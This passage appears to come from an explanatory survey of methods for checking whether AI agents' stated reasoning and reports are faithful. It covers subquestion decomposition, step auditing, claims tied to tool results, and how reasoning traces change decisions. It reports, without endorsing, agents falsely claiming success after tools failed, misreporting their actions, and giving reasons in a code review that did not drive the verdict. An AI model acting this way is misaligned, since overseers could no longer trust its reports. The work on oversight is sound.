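System designers can also structure a model's reasoning without retraining the model. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had an early Claude model break questions into simpler ones. In one version, it answered them all in a single conversation. In the other, it answered each in a fresh conversation that didn't contain the original question, then combined the answers.

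| Measure | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one conversation | Subquestions in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy lost when the prompt contained a bias | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Answers changed by planting mistakes in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

Splitting the question into subquestions made the answer depend more on the written steps, but it protected against bias only when the model answered the subquestions in separate conversations, because a biasing cue can't affect a step that never receives it. Using separate conversations lowered accuracy by about four points. The protection was also incomplete, since the model saw the whole question when it chose the subquestions and again when it combined the answers.

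Other designs check the reasoning steps themselves. DAGVUL makes each step cite the ones it depends on. Wang's poker agent contradicted its own rule about half as often when told to apply it mechanically. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVER, a system that audits an agent's reasoning before the agent acts on it. The model writes four lines of reasoning in different styles, and the system picks two that differ in structure. An auditor looks for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular arguments and unjustified inferences. The model then repairs only the faulty steps, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

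In one example, the agent had to find an arena's seating capacity. It guessed a range of 3,500 to 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The auditor rejected the guess, and the repaired version took the exact number from a source.

On questions that require combining facts from several documents, SAVER reduced Llama 3.1 8B's unsupported steps from 27.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 9.1%, and raised the share of correct answers from 38.3% to 43.7%. However, the same audit procedure guided the repairs and scored the results, which favours SAVER.

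Without the repair stage, unsupported steps made up 37.6% of the reasoning, but accuracy was 44.0%, slightly higher than with repairs. Some answers may have improved while others got worse, but the repairs changed the quality of the written argument far more than overall accuracy, as one would expect if many of the faulty steps had little influence on the answers. Good evidence for a step doesn't show that the step affected the verdict.

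### Tying each claim to a tool result

Claims about actions are easier to control because the harness already records the actions. FaithDetector checks for false claims after a report is finished, but a system can also require evidence for each claim before accepting it.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a scheme in which each claim must cite a tool call, a recorded value or another item in the record. Software checks simple facts, such as whether a call took place, the order of calls, and whether a file exists. A separate model checks claims in looser language, and receives only the claim and the cited source, not the conversation that led to them. It allows paraphrases but rejects any added fact or causal explanation that the source doesn't support.

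*NumTrace* (2026) applies the idea to numbers in financial reports. For each number, it records exactly where it appears in the source document, what the agent says it means, what it means in the source, and any calculation in between. An auditor can then tell a miscopied figure from a correct figure given for the wrong year. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) links the exact wording of a claim to the part of the tool record that came before it.

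A report can give evidence for every claim and still leave things out. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) therefore also requires a list, fixed in advance, of what the record must cover. In the payments review, that list would contain all 40 files, so 15 would show up as missing even if every sentence in the report were true. On 1,392 historical records from agent evaluations, the method reproduced the results of a manual audit, though sometimes the evidence justified no conclusion.

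This shows that the checking works, not that agents write more accurate reports when they know their claims need evidence. Zhu and colleagues' evidence contract is a closer test of whether they do, because no software verified what the agents wrote in its fields. The contract still almost eliminated false claims of success after a tool had failed.

### When giving reasons changes the decision

Requiring an agent to reason before it decides can change what it decides. Mendi and Bent (2026) studied this in *Why2Speak* with an assistant that follows a group conversation and chooses at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without a reasoning trace.

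| Version of Qwen3-8B | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trace | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original, with trace | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained to decide directly, no trace | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained to decide directly, with trace | 62.4% | 23.7% |

When the original model produced no reasoning trace, it spoke almost every time. Reasoning made it far more selective, but it then missed most of the moments when it should have spoken. The reported percentages imply that the test contained only 38 such moments, of which the model missed one without a trace and 22 with one. The best version in the table had learned to decide directly, so it left no reasoning to inspect. Making that version reason led it to speak more often when it shouldn't and to stay silent more often when it should have spoken.

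An AI security reviewer faces a similar choice when it decides whether to flag code. If engineers turn on reasoning to find out why the agent stayed silent, they may be examining a different decision procedure from the one that missed the bug. The direction of the change is also hard to predict. GPT-5.1 spoke more often when asked to reason.

Mendi and Bent then tried to train the original model to rely more on its trace by giving it a bonus for correct decisions that would have changed if the trace had been cut short. The bonus didn't measurably improve fidelity. Replacing the end of the trace with neutral filler changed even more decisions than cutting it off. Much of the apparent reliance was therefore on having a complete trace, regardless of its content, and the model could have earned the bonus without relying more on that content.

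The reasons did have some effect. Keeping the first half of the real trace moved decisions back towards those the model made with the full trace. Before the model began to reason, its activations contained little more information about the coming decision than the conversation did. In the version trained to decide directly, the decision could be read almost fully from the activations from the start.

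### Redesigning the payments review

The payments team could combine several of these measures, since they deal with different mismatches.

| Measure | Mismatch it addresses | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation training or verbalisation fine-tuning | Omitted causes that resemble the training cues | Influences of other kinds |
| Confession | Misreported actions and broken instructions | Lapses and influences the agent doesn't recognise |
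| Reviewing each file separately, with comments removed | The comment's influence, which it prevents | Anything else in the code that sways the agent |
| Auditing each step before the verdict | Conclusions that don't follow from the premises | Well-supported steps that had no effect on the verdict |
| Tying claims to tool results | Misreported actions, and invented causes in unopened files | True claims that the report gives too much weight |

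The harness could write the coverage line itself, so that the report shows "25 of 40 files" whatever the agent believes. It could also reject any claim about validation in a file the agent never opened. Removing comments before the review would be more dependable than training the agent to admit their influence, although some comments contain information that a reviewer needs.

The agent could list which endpoints validate their input, and ordinary software could make the final decision by applying the rule "release only if every endpoint validates its input". The stated rule would then produce the verdict. But the agent would still have to judge each endpoint, and its stated reasons for those judgements could be as unfaithful as its original report.

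How much each reason affected the verdict would remain the hardest thing to check. If the agent kept making the final decision itself, it could cite the right lines and truthfully say that the 25 files validate their input, even if the validation had hardly affected its verdict. Deleting the comment cut "safe to release" verdicts from 90% to 30%, but this doesn't show that validation accounts for the remaining 30%. To test that, the team would have to remove the validation as well and run the agent again. If the rate stayed near 30%, something else would be producing those approvals, and none of these measures would identify it.
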